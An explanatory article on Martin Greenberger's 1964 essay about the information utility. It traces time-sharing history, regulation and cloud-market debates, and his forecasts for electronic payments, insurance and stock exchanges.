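# Martin Greenberger's "The Computers of Tomorrow" (1964) and the Information Utility

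## What was "The Computers of Tomorrow", and where did its idea come from?

Martin Greenberger's *The Computers of Tomorrow* is an essay about the future of computing, published in the May 1964 issue of *The Atlantic*. Its central claim is that companies could sell computing over communication lines, roughly as power companies sell electricity. Greenberger called such a company an information utility. It would supply programs and stored information as well as calculation, and its subscribers would include households, schools and factories. Other writers of the 1960s more often used the term "computer utility", and many of them meant only the supply of computing power. "Barring unforeseen obstacles", Greenberger wrote at the end of the essay, such a service "may be as commonplace by 2000 AD as telephone service is today".

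Greenberger was then an associate professor at the School of Industrial Management of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and had worked with computers for fourteen years. He regularly used Project MAC, a research project that MIT had started in 1963 with money from the US Defense Department, and was building his own simulation system on its computer. The computer's users already had a small version of what he was describing, so knowing about it makes much of the essay easier to understand.

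### Computing in 1964

Greenberger thought the United States probably had more than twenty thousand computers. Other counts from the time were close to his. A year later, an editorial in the trade magazine *Computers and Automation* (1965) gave about 18,000, and *Time* magazine gave 22,500 in the same month, according to an anniversary article (Time, 2015). Businesses used these machines for payrolls, inventories and customer accounts, and scientists used them for calculation.

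Most of this work ran in batches. A user handed in a complete job, an operator merged it with other people's jobs on a tape, and the computer worked through the tape one job at a time, without the users present. Robert Fano directed Project MAC, and Fernando Corbató led the programming of MIT's time-sharing system. In *Time-Sharing on Computers*, an article for general readers, Fano and Corbató (1966) wrote that users waited hours and sometimes days for an answer that might take the machine seconds. Correcting even a small mistake in a program meant waiting several more hours.

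Batch processing suited the people who had to keep an expensive computer busy. In *The Two Sides of Time Sharing* (1965), Greenberger compared the computer centre with the tool counter in an aircraft factory. The clerk wants to keep the whole queue moving, while the mechanic wants the right wrench at once because a costly machine is standing idle. Operations managers and programmers had the same conflict in computer centres. Greenberger thought this conflict was the most important single motive for developing time-sharing, which he called "a concession to the user".

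### How time-sharing worked

Time-sharing lets many people use one computer at once. It works because someone at a keyboard spends most of a session reading, thinking and typing, which leaves the computer free to serve others. Fano's *The MAC System* (1964) reproduces the complete record of one of his own sessions, on 9 June 1964, in which he wrote, corrected and ran a program for finding prime numbers. He reported in *IEEE Spectrum* (1965) that he was connected for about an hour, including two telephone calls. The session used 1.3 minutes of computer time.

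A user dialled the computer over a telephone line from a terminal, usually an electric typewriter or a teletype machine. A master program called the supervisor prompted for the user's name, project and password. It refused access if the password was wrong, if the user had used up the month's allowance of computer time, or if the system was full. Each command the user then typed called up a program, which the supervisor copied from a disk into the computer's fast memory and let run for a few seconds.

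The rule for sharing out those seconds in mid-1964, according to IEEE Spectrum, was roughly that the smallest programs had the highest priority and could run for up to 4 seconds, while larger programs had lower priority but got longer turns, in multiples of 4 seconds. If a program had not finished when its turn ended, the supervisor moved it out to a magnetic drum, saved the exact state of the machine, lowered the program's priority by one step and brought in the next one. At its next turn, the program continued from where it had stopped. A user with a quick question therefore did not have to wait for another user's long calculation to finish. When no one at a terminal needed the computer, it went back to ordinary batch work.

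Greenberger wrote in Computers and Automation that the MIT computer served over 100 terminals in the spring of 1965 but allowed no more than 30 to be active at once, to keep its responses quick. A year earlier the limit had been 24, for 108 terminals and just over 200 users. Time's cover story of April 1965 put the number of users at some 400. People often could not log in. Fano reported that the most common reaction was "enthusiasm mixed with a great deal of frustration", and he compared the users' impatience, within about half a year of regular service, to that of a public utility's customers.

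People outside the universities were more doubtful about time-sharing. In the month Greenberger's essay appeared, Dartmouth College demonstrated time-sharing on a General Electric computer, according to *Timesharing*, from the online History of Computer Communications, and General Electric soon built its sales around the technique. But when Computers and Automation surveyed managers of large computer installations for its April 1965 issue, nearly all knew what time-sharing could do and thought it would not be safe to adopt for another three to five years.

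### Simulation by telephone

At Project MAC, Greenberger and six colleagues developed the OPS system, which ran on top of MIT's time-sharing system. Someone at a terminal could use it to calculate with tables of numbers, fit statistical models, write programs and simulate processes in which one event follows another, such as customers arriving at a counter. They could switch between these tasks without starting over. The first OPS manual dates from 1964, the year of the essay.

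The example in *The Two Sides of Time Sharing* is how long a one-second request has to wait, on average, on a time-sharing system with N terminals, for values of N from 1 to 50. Suppose that one processor serves the terminals in strict rotation and works on each request for one second at a time. In the worst case, every other terminal has a request in the queue and the wait is N − 1 seconds, or 49 seconds with fifty terminals, ignoring the time it takes to move programs in and out of memory. The average is harder to work out because it depends on how often people make requests and how much work they ask for. An administrator could find it by varying the number of terminals on the real system, but that would annoy everyone connected to it, and a simulation avoids this problem.

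Greenberger wanted the researcher to combine all the available methods, going back and forth among statistics from the real system, a simulation, and a set of equations for the queue. He expected this to take weeks or even months under batch processing, but hoped that systems like OPS would eventually reduce it to a single afternoon at a terminal.

In the essay, Greenberger proposed offering much the same thing to the public. A manager with a "what if" question would reach a simulation service "by a procedure as simple as dialing a telephone number". Most such people could not build a model alone, so a simulation centre would help them make and check one, and the information utility would connect them to the data they needed. He also proposed that the utility's designers use the service to simulate each new service, revise it and simulate it again before any customer depended on it. He was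 thinking especially of an automated stock exchange, where a design mistake could cost millions of dollars and nobody could experiment on the live exchange. A working prototype might also persuade doubters.

This applies the method of the fifty terminals to something much larger, which is probably harder than he made it sound. A processor handles its queue by rules that programmers wrote, whereas traders on an exchange can change their behaviour once they see how a new system affects them. A model built from their old habits would not capture that change.

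### Where the idea came from

Greenberger began with an article that Vannevar Bush, who had directed American scientific research during the war, published in the same magazine, *The Atlantic*, in July 1945. Bush predicted that the calculating machines of the future would be electrical, versatile, very fast and controlled by instructions. Greenberger called the predictions "a virtual bull's-eye" and noted that Bush had only extrapolated from the technology of the day, without assuming stored programs or counting on the transistor. This gave Greenberger a precedent for his own method but little of his subject, because the predictions he lists from Bush are all about what the machines would be able to do, not about selling their services to subscribers.

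The comparison with power companies goes back at least to 1958, when the American computing manager Walter Bauer made it. But the idea reached the essay more directly through John McCarthy, a computer scientist then at MIT whose main interest was artificial intelligence. McCarthy had been thinking about time-sharing since 1955, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Compatible Time-Sharing System (1961-1973)* (2011). His memo *A Time Sharing Operator Program for our Projected IBM 709*, dated 1 January 1959, proposed it for a computer that MIT expected to receive the next year. He guessed that time-sharing would cut the time needed to solve a problem by a factor of five.

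Who deserves credit for time-sharing is disputed. Fano and Corbató credited the British mathematician Christopher Strachey, who published a paper on the subject in 1959, while History of Computer Communications describes Strachey and McCarthy as working independently. McCarthy rejected both versions in *Reminiscences on the history of time sharing* (1983). He wrote that Strachey had meant several programs sharing a machine, with perhaps one person correcting a program while conventional jobs ran alongside, and not many users who could each behave as though they had the computer to themselves. McCarthy was defending his own claim, and it has been suggested that his memo was actually written in 1960. He doubted this because by the end of 1959 he would have used the computer's newer name. He also reported that Strachey himself had drawn the distinction between the two ideas, which seems the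 stronger evidence.

Around 1959 MIT convened a faculty committee on its long-range computing needs. Greenberger recalled in Computers and Automation that the members almost unanimously wanted a very large computer with 100 or more terminals in offices, laboratories and classrooms. McCarthy, who became the committee's chairman, recalled that his predecessor's ideas had clashed with everyone else's and that management then stalled. When MIT's president proposed surveying the institute's computer users about demand, McCarthy thought it was like asking ditch diggers whether they needed steam shovels. The two accounts are compatible if the members agreed on the goal but argued about how to reach it, which is more or less what McCarthy described.

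McCarthy presented the committee's reasoning in the spring of 1961, in a lecture series that the School of Industrial Management sponsored for MIT's centennial. Greenberger edited the lectures as a book, *Computers and the World of the Future* (1962), first published as *Management and the Computer of the Future*, according to Open Library. Among the other speakers, J. C. R. Licklider argued for starting work on interactive computers immediately, and Fano discussed the prospects for an automated library. The last section of McCarthy's lecture introduced what Fano summarised as a "community utility", able to supply computer power to each customer "where, when, and in the amount needed". Greenberger recalled that computer users in the audience seemed attentive, but that the managements of the computer and communications companies still needed convincing.

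The Defense Department was easier to convince. In October 1962 Licklider took charge of computing research at its Advanced Research Projects Agency and made time-sharing his top priority. The agency gave Project MAC $3 million a year, according to History of Computer Communications. Corbató's group at MIT had first demonstrated a time-sharing program in November 1961, and the new money let Project MAC run it as a daily service.

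By May 1964, the comparison with electricity was some years old and an experimental utility was running on Greenberger's campus. His essay does not mention McCarthy. Fano also compared computing to electricity at a symposium in Washington the following month. He likened the computer of the day to the early steam engine, which was far stronger than any person or animal but could not help individuals in their daily work until power companies began distributing electricity. Fano's intended customers were people doing intellectual work, such as designers who needed to check on one another's progress or programmers who wanted to use one another's procedures.

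The customers Greenberger imagined for an information utility included banks, insurance companies and stock exchanges. His essay was new in working out the idea for these businesses in some detail and presenting it to readers of a general magazine. Once such businesses depended on the utility, its ownership would matter even to people who never used a terminal, and he asked whether the government should regulate it.

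## Could computing be sold like electricity, and who would own the utility?

Greenberger began by comparing the range of uses for electricity and computing. People use electric current for light, heat, sound and machinery, and they use computers to calculate, search records, control instruments and play games. Ten years earlier, computers had been too unreliable for people to depend on them as they did on electricity, but by 1964 better components had nearly removed the problem. He then asked why computing had not spread through industry as electricity had, and whether the obstacles were temporary.

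### The price of small amounts

Computing seemed cheap enough to sell like electricity. Three cents kept a large light bulb burning all night, and it also bought about 30,000 additions or similar operations on a large computer, enough to balance many monthly bank statements. Computing was also getting steadily cheaper, while electricity rates had hardly changed in twenty years. But Greenberger's figure left out overhead, communication and programming, and these costs caused most of the trouble later.

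Overhead was a problem when customers wanted only a little computing at a time. A power company can easily supply a single watt-hour, but on a time-shared computer the work of switching between users could raise the cost to several times the simple estimate. If it tripled the cost, for example, three cents would buy 10,000 operations instead of 30,000. Long jobs also had to wait at busy times, whereas electricity arrives at once. Greenberger expected both problems to shrink, because manufacturers had not designed the computers of 1964 for time-sharing and much of the crowding came from users who paid nothing. Prices that varied with the amount and type of use would reduce the crowding.

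He took three other differences more seriously. People could get electricity by flipping a switch, but computers seemed complicated and forbidding, and most potential users were nowhere near one. Electrical appliances have their functions built in, while a general-purpose computer does almost all the work itself and uses its terminals for little except typing and printing. Electricity is also much the same for every customer and needs no guidance from them, whereas someone at a terminal directs the computation as it runs.

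Greenberger thought the shortage of appliances would ease with time, because most electrical appliances had come well after the power lines. He returned to this history in *The Two Sides of Time Sharing* (1965). New York's first electric service powered light bulbs and an occasional elevator, toaster or iron. The law required a gas light beside every electric one in case the electricity failed, though few of the gas lights were ever needed. Greenberger thought computing in 1965 was at about the same stage, and that it was too early to argue about whether time-sharing was good or bad.

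Even with better equipment, people would still use computing and electricity differently, because they wanted time-sharing for the ability to steer a computation. This difference also affects competition. A household can plug the same toaster into any company's current, but a subscriber who has written programs for one utility's computer may have to rewrite them for another's. Greenberger warned that a utility's own software might be useless on other machines, but he did not extend the point to customers who wanted to switch utilities.

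### Peak load and regulation

Greenberger thought government regulation was perhaps the most important question. He put it as a choice between a public utility and private ownership, but the telephone and electricity companies he used as examples were privately owned and regulated, so he seems to have meant a choice between regulated and unregulated companies. He also asked whether there would be one national utility, like the telephone company AT&T, or many separate ones, like Consolidated Edison and Boston Gas. Some large firms might run their own, just as some generated their own electricity.

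All of these questions depended on cost. Unlike an oil company, a supplier of electricity or computation can't store its product, so it needs enough equipment to meet peak demand. Much of that equipment stands idle the rest of the time. Suppose a computer costs $100 an hour to own and can finish 100 jobs an hour. If customers keep it full, each job has to bring in $1 to cover the cost of the machine. If demand peaks at 100 jobs an hour but averages only 25, each job has to bring in $4. In general, the equipment cost per job is the cost per job at full use divided by the average fraction of capacity in use.

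Peak demand is probably less of a problem for computing than for electric light, because some computation can wait until the evening. MIT already ran batch work during its computer's quiet periods, and customers with different busy hours could share the same capacity. Greenberger noted that some users could tolerate delay, but he did not include this in his argument about peak loads.

Greenberger gave two reasons why governments regulated electricity. The equipment was expensive, and competing companies might waste money on duplicate distribution lines. An information utility could use existing communication lines, which weakened the case for regulating it. But each utility would also need a vast and expensive set of programs to run its computers and provide its services, and competing utilities might all pay for much the same work. He wrote that this "may tip the balance in favor of a regulated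 monopoly".

In favor of private ownership, Greenberger noted that competition encourages imagination and hard work, and that nobody had yet built an information utility. He left the choice open, although some later writers have called him an advocate of public control. He thought that if the industry stayed private, "one or two firms of giant proportions" would probably dominate it. These firms might come from the communications or computer industries, or from among large computer users.

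### Was computing a natural monopoly?

In November 1966 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate telephone service in the United States, opened an inquiry into how far the computer and communications industries depended on each other. According to History of Computer Communications, Manley Irwin, an FCC employee who took part in the inquiry, wrote that year that data centres were expected to sell computing power to the public within a decade, somewhat as companies sold electricity.

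Lee Selwyn, in *Economies of Scale in Computer Use* (1970), a doctoral thesis from Greenberger's school at MIT, thought the FCC had perhaps approached the subject from the wrong direction, since the use of telephone lines was only one part of it. He wanted to know whether large computers produced computing more cheaply than small ones, because such savings are the usual argument for regulating a monopoly. If the cost per unit keeps falling as a company grows, the largest company can undersell the others and then charge what it likes. A government can prevent this by giving one company an exclusive franchise and limiting its profits. Selwyn added that the product must also be a necessity, and he believed computing had become one.

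He started from Grosch's law, a rule from the late 1940s about the price of computers:

computing power = C × (system cost)²

C is a constant that depends on the technology of the time. A computer that costs twice as much should do four times the work, so each unit of work costs half as much. Later measurements by Kenneth Knight gave exponents of 2.5 for scientific work and 3.1 for commercial work, which would make large computers even more economical.

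A large computer also needs more staff, space and supplies, which might cancel the saving. Selwyn sorted 1,039 federal computer installations into eight groups by size and found that total operating expenses rose more slowly than the computer's rent. They were proportional to the rent raised to the power 0.7657, so a computer with twice the rent cost about 1.7 times as much to run in total. If it also did four times the work, as Grosch's law predicts, each unit of work cost about 43% as much. However, federal accounting differed from business accounting, and the eight group averages don't show the differences between individual installations.

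*Microeconomics and the Market for Computer Services* (1973) argued that larger installations had lower average personnel costs only because the same staff supported bigger machines. A programming manager can supervise only so many people, and the difficulty of a program may grow exponentially with its size. These limits complicate Greenberger's main argument for a monopoly, which was the cost of software. A single utility would avoid writing the same program twice, but it might write each one less efficiently.

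Selwyn also looked at nearly 10,000 computers in manufacturing. In industries where the average establishment was twice as large, the computers were only about 35% more powerful. He took this as a sign that companies with small plants bought more computing power than they needed because large machines were cheaper per unit of work. They might also have bought large machines for prestige, which Selwyn listed among companies' reasons for wanting their own computer.

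Sharing a large computer added costs. In one major time-sharing system, the parts needed for sharing made up more than half of the hardware cost, and the software might cost as much as $6 million. Customers also had to pay for terminals and telephone lines, and many worried about keeping their records on someone else's machine. In his 1966 article "The Information Utility", Selwyn had confidently expected the "time-shared public utility" to become established. By 1970 he found the case for regulation inconclusive, because nobody knew whether the savings from size would exceed the costs of sharing. He recommended first removing the obstacles to shared use. He also pointed to new software companies that spread the cost of a program over many clients, which could reduce the duplication Greenberger feared without creating a monopoly.

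The FCC's inquiry ended in 1971 with a decision to leave data processing unregulated, and a second inquiry kept this approach in 1980. Telephone lines remained regulated. An American computing company could therefore rent its lines from a public utility without becoming a utility itself.

### The time-sharing boom and the slump

By then customers had been buying time-sharing for several years. In the April 1965 issue of Computers and Automation, Greenberger guessed that by 1969 interactive computing would dominate computer use in research, engineering and education across the country. He wrote that he could no more imagine going back to the old methods than trading his telephone for a carrier pigeon.

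Early prices were attractive. In the mid-1960s, Time reported that a company could have 25 hours a month on a shared General Electric computer for $350, or $14 an hour, while renting the whole machine cost $13,000 a month. General Electric had 88 customers and IBM had 50. Experts expected time-sharing to make up at least half of a $5 billion computer business by 1970.

The commercial market was much smaller than that. History of Computer Communications puts time-sharing sales at only $20 million in 1968 and cites a *Business Week* forecast of $2.5 billion within five years. Some 800 service bureaus, which sold computing and related services to other companies, took in $650 million in 1966, so most of their business must have been something other than time-sharing. Greenberger's guess was too early for business customers, but it may have been closer for universities, whose internal use is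 not included in sales figures.

One reason was the price of equipment. The same issue of Computers and Automation put terminals with a keyboard and graphic display at $40,000 to $50,000 each, when widespread use would require a price of $5,000 to $10,000. Another was office politics. The aerospace company Northrop had ordered a central General Electric computer for its divisions across the United States and abroad, but put the order under review after divisional managers realised they would lose control of their own data processing.

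Investors were enthusiastic anyway. Shares in one new firm, University Computing Company, rose from $1.50 to $155 in three years. In January 1969, banks raised their prime lending rate to a record 7%, and Congress later increased the tax on capital gains. Money for new technology companies became scarce, and over the next two years many of them closed or looked for a buyer. General Electric had planned for company-owned computers to become as rare as company-owned power plants. In May 1970 it agreed to sell most of its computer business to Honeywell. It kept its time-sharing service in the United States and Canada, and refused as much as $200 million for it, although the service had never made a profit.

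History of Computer Communications puts much of the blame on telephone charges, which made time-sharing unprofitable once terminals were more than about a hundred miles from the computer. Greenberger was right that a utility would not have to build its own network, but it still had to pay to use someone else's. Suppliers could reduce these charges by opening computer centres nearer their customers. General Electric had centres in New York, Phoenix and Valley Forge. But each centre then served fewer people, so suppliers lost part of the advantage of a large computer.

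The hundred-mile limit cannot be the whole explanation, because the industry recovered. Quartz, a business news site, reports that about 150 American firms eventually sold time-sharing, and that the best known, Tymshare, was handling 450,000 sessions a month by 1978. At the Computer History Museum's *Timesharing/Professional Services Workshop* (2009), former managers and engineers from these companies said the business ended in the middle or late 1980s.

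### Smaller computers

Most of them blamed minicomputers and personal computers. Mike Wyman of Interactive Data Corporation recalled that departments stopped buying time-sharing once they could buy a minicomputer. Nick Rawlings of National CSS thought personal computer software had done the most damage. His company had sold word processing and spreadsheets by the hour, and customers saw no point in paying even five dollars an hour for programs they could run on their own desks. Wyman thought the internet came too late to be the cause, since "we were already dead and buried" by the time it arrived.

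The competition was visible as early as 1965, when the issue of Computers and Automation that carried Greenberger's forecast also advertised the PDP-8, a computer that sat on a desk and cost $18,000 with its software. At General Electric's time-sharing price of $14 an hour, a department would take more than four years to spend that much if it used 25 hours a month, and about thirteen months if it used 100. This comparison ignores staff costs and the differences between the machines, but it shows why the heaviest users had the most reason to leave time-sharing. Ninety-one companies introduced minicomputers between 1968 and 1972.

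Ann Hardy of Tymshare told the Computer History Museum workshop that Grosch's law had been "repealed". Once a small computer could do the work as cheaply as a share of a large one, there was little reason to consider computing a natural monopoly. Selwyn's measurements may have been sound for the computers of the 1960s, but they could not show what the next generation of machines would cost.

Interactive Data Corporation survived because it sold access to databases of information that its customers could not produce on a computer of their own. This supports Greenberger's decision to include stored information among the utility's products.

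### Cloud computing

Cloud computing brought back shared machines, now in large warehouses full of servers. Customers avoid the expense of buying and maintaining equipment, and the supplier spreads thousands of customers' work over the same machines. The two largest suppliers in Britain and the European Union are Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published its final decision on the cloud computing market in July 2025. It concluded that "Competition is not working well", according to Data Centre Review's *AWS, Microsoft to face competition probe* (2025). AWS and Microsoft each had up to about 40% of British customers' spending, with Google third, according to Morningstar's *Amazon, Microsoft harming UK competition in cloud computing*. City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags 'harmful' cloud dominance* put their combined share at up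 to 70%.

This is very close to the "one or two firms" that Greenberger expected to dominate a private industry. His list of candidates also fits Amazon, which was an online retailer, and so a big user of computers, before it sold computing to others. However, the market is not a monopoly, as the law firm Steptoe pointed out in *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments*, which named Google, IBM, Oracle and Alibaba among the other major suppliers.

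Much of the regulators' concern is about how hard it is to leave a supplier, a problem that the comparison with electricity hides. Cloud companies charge "egress fees" when customers move data out, and a program built around one company's services may not work with another's. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) recommended that the authority prioritize investigating whether AWS and Microsoft should have "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let it impose specific rules on them.

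On 31 March 2026 the CMA took a milder course and accepted non-binding commitments from both companies on egress fees and on making their services work with others, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation*. It also announced an investigation of Microsoft's business software, but decided not to investigate either company's cloud services for the time being, according to the law firm Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*.

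On 25 June 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that the cloud services AWS and Microsoft Azure should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, the European Union's law on dominant online platforms. Neither service met the law's usual thresholds for users and revenue, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026). According to a Chinese news report, TMTPost's *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人*, the Commission cited their large customer bases and the high cost of switching, and found that much of the growth from AI demand was staying with the same two companies.

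Both authorities are trying to make competition work better, and neither has proposed the regulated monopoly that Greenberger considered, with an exclusive franchise and controlled prices. After a final gatekeeper decision, Amazon and Microsoft would have six months to bring their cloud services into line with the European rules.

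## What did he expect it to do to money, insurance, markets and personal records?

Greenberger expected the information utility to change the industries that used it as well as the one that supplied it. He gave the most thought to banking. He sketched an electronic payment system in the 1964 essay and worked out the details a year later in "Banking and the Information Utility", an article in Computers and Automation.

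### Paying with a money key

The money key was a plastic card that carried its owner's account number. Suppose a customer with $200 in her account buys a $30 coat. The shop assistant puts the customer's card into a terminal and enters the price. The terminal sends the price, the account number and the shop's identity over a telephone line to the credit exchange, the central computer system that holds the accounts. The exchange checks her balance and credit rating, subtracts $30, records the purchase and approves the sale. If she had only $20 and no credit, it would send a warning to the terminal instead. Her wages, dividends and gifts would enter the account similarly, and she would receive regular statements.

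Greenberger suggested printing the owner's photograph on the card or having the computer recognise the owner's voice, to keep thieves from using it. The exchange could also block a lost card as soon as the owner reported it.

Small purchases were a problem because the exchange had to process each one immediately, and buying a newspaper was not worth the cost of a call. Distance made this worse, as the article shows with J. G. Bowen, a New Yorker who visits his sick mother in Wichita and wants to buy her flowers. A $5 purchase may not justify a long-distance connection to his credit exchange, but a $100 withdrawal does, so he uses his money key to get cash from a Wichita bank for a small charge. Shops could also save up their small sales and send them to the exchange together.

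Alternatively, the bank could give Bowen a "money card" that stored the $100 electronically. The florist would put it into a device that already held the shop's money card, and the device would move $5 from one card to the other without contacting the exchange. A thief could therefore keep spending from a stolen money card until the balance ran out, as with cash. Greenberger thought the device would be harder to design than the card, since it had to be cheap enough for small shops and almost impossible to tamper with. A device rigged to add money to customers' cards would become "a counterfeiting machine unparalleled in the annals of crime".

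### Cards, checks and cash since 1965

Card payments now work much as Greenberger described, except that no single exchange holds all the accounts. A network such as Visa or Mastercard passes the shop's request to the bank that issued the card, and that bank approves or refuses the sale.

The United States might have had something closer to his central exchange. According to Federal Reserve History's *Electronic Point-of-Sale Payments* (2024), in 1973 banks in Ohio and Atlanta asked the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to run a payment network for shops. Smaller banks tended to support the idea because they feared that larger ones would push them aside. The large banks and card companies did not want the competition, and Justice Department officials did not think small banks needed "some vast public utility serving them". A national commission advised against the plan in 1977,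 which left the networks to private companies.

Greenberger was right to worry about the cost of checking small purchases. In the late 1960s a shop had to telephone for approval, which could take five to twenty minutes. Banks let shops skip the call for purchases below a certain limit, but thieves learned the limits and made many purchases just under them. In 1973 the company that later became Visa opened a computer network that cut a typical wait for another bank's approval from four or five minutes to 56 seconds. Even then, most purchases were below the limits.

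Greenberger's plan for using computer checks to block a lost money key depended on the owner noticing that it was gone, and he missed the case of a thief who had only the account number. *Effects of Information Technology on Financial Services Systems* (1984), an Office of Technology Assessment report for Congress, pointed out that such a thief could keep using the number until the owner read the next statement. The report also noted that it was already very difficult to rent a car without a major credit card, and that people might eventually need guaranteed access to basic financial services. Greenberger did not discuss what would happen to people who could not get a money key.

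In 1965 Greenberger thought that automatic credit might be "challenging checks for sovereignty" within 15 years, and that banking would probably become a vast electronic information system within 25 to 30. The table shows how many payments Americans made by each method. The figures up to 2003 come from the Federal Reserve Bulletin's *Recent Payment Trends in the United States* (2007), and those for 2024 from the Federal Reserve's *National Payment Volumes, Top-Line Data (CY 2015-24)*. The two sources may not count payments in the same way, but the differences between years are large.

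| Year | Checks (billions) | Card and other electronic payments (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 23.0 | 0.5 |
| 1979 | 32.8 | 5.5 |
| 1995 | 49.5 | 14.7 |
| 2003 | 37.3 | 44.1 |
| 2024 | 9.2 | 227.4 |

The 15-year forecast was much too early. In 1979 there were six checks for every electronic payment, and electronic payments did not overtake checks until the early 2000s. Greenberger's 30-year forecast was more accurate. By 1984, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, bank customers could get cash from machines across the country at any hour, and some could pay bills from a home computer. But in 1995, at the end of the 30 years, Americans were still writing more than three checks for every electronic payment, so the change had gone further inside the banks than among their customers.

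Greenberger predicted that companies would stop mailing pay checks and send wages over the network at night, perhaps every day. In 1972, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco began running the first network for direct transfers between bank accounts, which employers now use to pay wages. These transfers accounted for 74% of the value of noncash payments in 2024. Checks have become a method for large payments. They made up only 4% of noncash payments that year but 17% of the value, and the average check was for $2,653.

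Cash has lasted too. O'Brien and Phelps (2026), in *2026 Findings from the Diary of Consumer Payment Choice*, reported that Americans used it for 14% of their payments in 2025, or about six a month per person. Five out of six cash payments were for less than $25. Greenberger expected cash to survive for purchases too small to justify the cost of a call, but that cost is no longer the reason people use it. They made about 17 in-person payments of less than $25 per month, and only about five of those were in cash, so most small purchases evidently justify an electronic message. O'Brien and Phelps pointed to other advantages of cash, such as anonymity and its usefulness as a backup. About 70% of in-person cash payments came from people who would rather have paid some other way.

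The money card had less success. Mondex, a British card that stored money on a chip, began trials in 1995 but never became common. Hong Kong's Octopus card, which began on public transport in 1997, did become common, perhaps because people already had a daily use for it.

Greenberger also expected the credit exchange to offer discounts to customers who paid immediately instead of waiting for a monthly bill. Many American cards now do nearly the opposite, rewarding people for buying on credit. Federal Reserve History explains that competing card issuers may charge shops more to pay for these rewards. The number of credit card payments grew from 51 billion in 2021 to 67.1 billion in 2024, faster than the number of debit card payments.

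### Insurance priced for one person

In 1964 insurance agents sold a fairly small number of fixed plans, and people with different risks often paid the same premium. Greenberger proposed putting an insurer's statistics into a central computer, with terminals in its field offices, so that it could design a policy for each customer. A customer whose children had grown up could type in the change and learn within minutes how much the premium would fall. If self-service was unprofitable, an agent could act as a go-between, or the computer might sell the policies itself "via persuasive discourse with the customer". Equitable Life, a large insurer, was reportedly planning a network of 114 terminals that would take five years and cost $12 million.

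He expected low-risk customers to leave the fixed plans. Suppose nine people with expected claims of $100 a year share a plan with one person whose expected claims are $1,100. The total is $2,000, so each pays $200, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit. A competitor that can tell them apart offers the nine a premium of $100. If three accept, the seven who stay have expected claims totaling $1,700, and the old plan has to charge each of them about $243. That gives the other low-risk customers even more reason to leave, and once they have all gone, the last person pays $1,100.

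Greenberger described the "gradual drift" of profitable customers to personalised insurance but did not mention that the price would rise for the people they left behind. He thought the drift would let the new insurer cut its rates further. In the example, the insurer could not do so because it must still cover $100 of expected claims for each low-risk customer.

He also estimated that about half of all customers would get better rates. In the example nine out of ten do, because one person's very high expected claims raise the average far above what most of the group costs. But if nine people have expected claims of $300 and one has expected claims of $100, the shared premium is $280 and only one person gains. Greenberger's estimate is right when as many people fall below the average as above it, and he gave no evidence that this is true of insurance customers.

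Car insurance offers a partial test. American car insurers set premiums by multiplying a base rate by factors for the driver, the vehicle, the location, past accidents and credit problems, and the amount of cover. Some also offer to monitor how a customer drives. In *Buying Data from Consumers*, Jin and Vasserman (2019) studied one large insurer's monitoring program, using records of more than a million drivers from 2012 to 2016. New customers could plug a device into their car for up to six months to record how far and how fast they drove, whether they drove at night and how hard they braked. The insurer used the results to adjust later premiums.

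Safer drivers were more likely to join the monitoring, as Greenberger would have expected. In the six months after monitoring, drivers who had completed it made 22% fewer claims than unmonitored drivers. The best-scoring fifth made 60% fewer, and the worst-scoring fifth made 40% more. The average discount was 7%.

But only about 10% to 20% of new customers completed the program. Jin and Vasserman estimated that the average driver would give up $93 to avoid monitoring, whether for privacy or because careful driving takes effort. Customers were also slow to change insurers, unlike the ten people in the example, who leave as soon as they see a better price. The average driver could have saved $284 a year by switching. In a revised version, Jin and Vasserman (2021) concluded that this kind of reluctance kept the unmonitored pool from collapsing.

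The study also found that the device reduced drivers' claims by about 30% while it was in the car, a benefit Greenberger had not mentioned. Pricing people separately only moves costs between customers, but fewer accidents reduce the total. NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), a summary of the research, put the overall gain at about $13 per driver per year, about two-thirds of it from safer driving. Some of the gain went to the insurer as profit. No other company could see the scores, so the insurer could undercut its rivals' prices for safe drivers and still charge them well above cost.

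### A stock exchange without a trading floor

Greenberger reported that some people who knew the New York Stock Exchange well thought a computer could run all of it. They saw no need for specialists, the floor traders who each managed the market in particular shares. If one investor wants to buy 100 shares at $50 and another wants to sell 100 at that price, matching them is simple. But if many people want to sell and nobody wants to buy, the price may drop suddenly. Specialists were supposed to soften such drops by buying with their own money.

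On the automated exchange, investors would send their orders directly to an information utility. It would check each buyer's account at the credit exchange, match the order, adjust the accounts and collect a commission. It would also "make a market", which means buying and selling when other investors would not. Greenberger did not explain whose money this would put at risk.

Much of the automation happened, although slowly. *Computers and Automation* mentioned a planned system called TRADIVAC, which would match brokers' orders electronically and was expected to make a profit once it handled 70,000 shares a day. Nasdaq opened in February 1971 and showed dealers' prices on screens across the United States, but at first the dealers still traded by telephone. Toronto's exchange began trading some shares by computer in 1977. The New York Stock Exchange kept its specialists until 2008, when it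 replaced them with "designated market makers". They still have a duty to keep trading orderly, but computers match most orders.

Greenberger suspected that brokers might survive even after they became unnecessary, and they have. Since 2011, American rules have required brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders against credit limits before sending them on, which is close to the check he proposed. Payment takes longer than he imagined. American share trades have settled in one business day since May 2024, down from two.

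He expected much more from linking the exchange to central control of credit. He blamed borrowing by investors for much of the fall in share prices in May 1962 and for worsening the crash of 1929. He thought a utility that tracked everyone's borrowing could stop people from taking on too much debt, and that the country might then be "within an arm's length of stabilizing the behavior of its economy". Nobody has built such a system, so later crashes do not test his idea directly, though they show how much the system would have had to handle.

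On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage loss. Many big investors were using "portfolio insurance", a strategy of selling more as prices fell. Their sales pushed prices down further, which led them to sell still more. A limit on borrowing would not have stopped investors from selling shares they already owned. Nasdaq was only partly automated, and many people could not reach its dealers by telephone during the crash. Nasdaq then required dealers to take part in a system that carried out small orders automatically.

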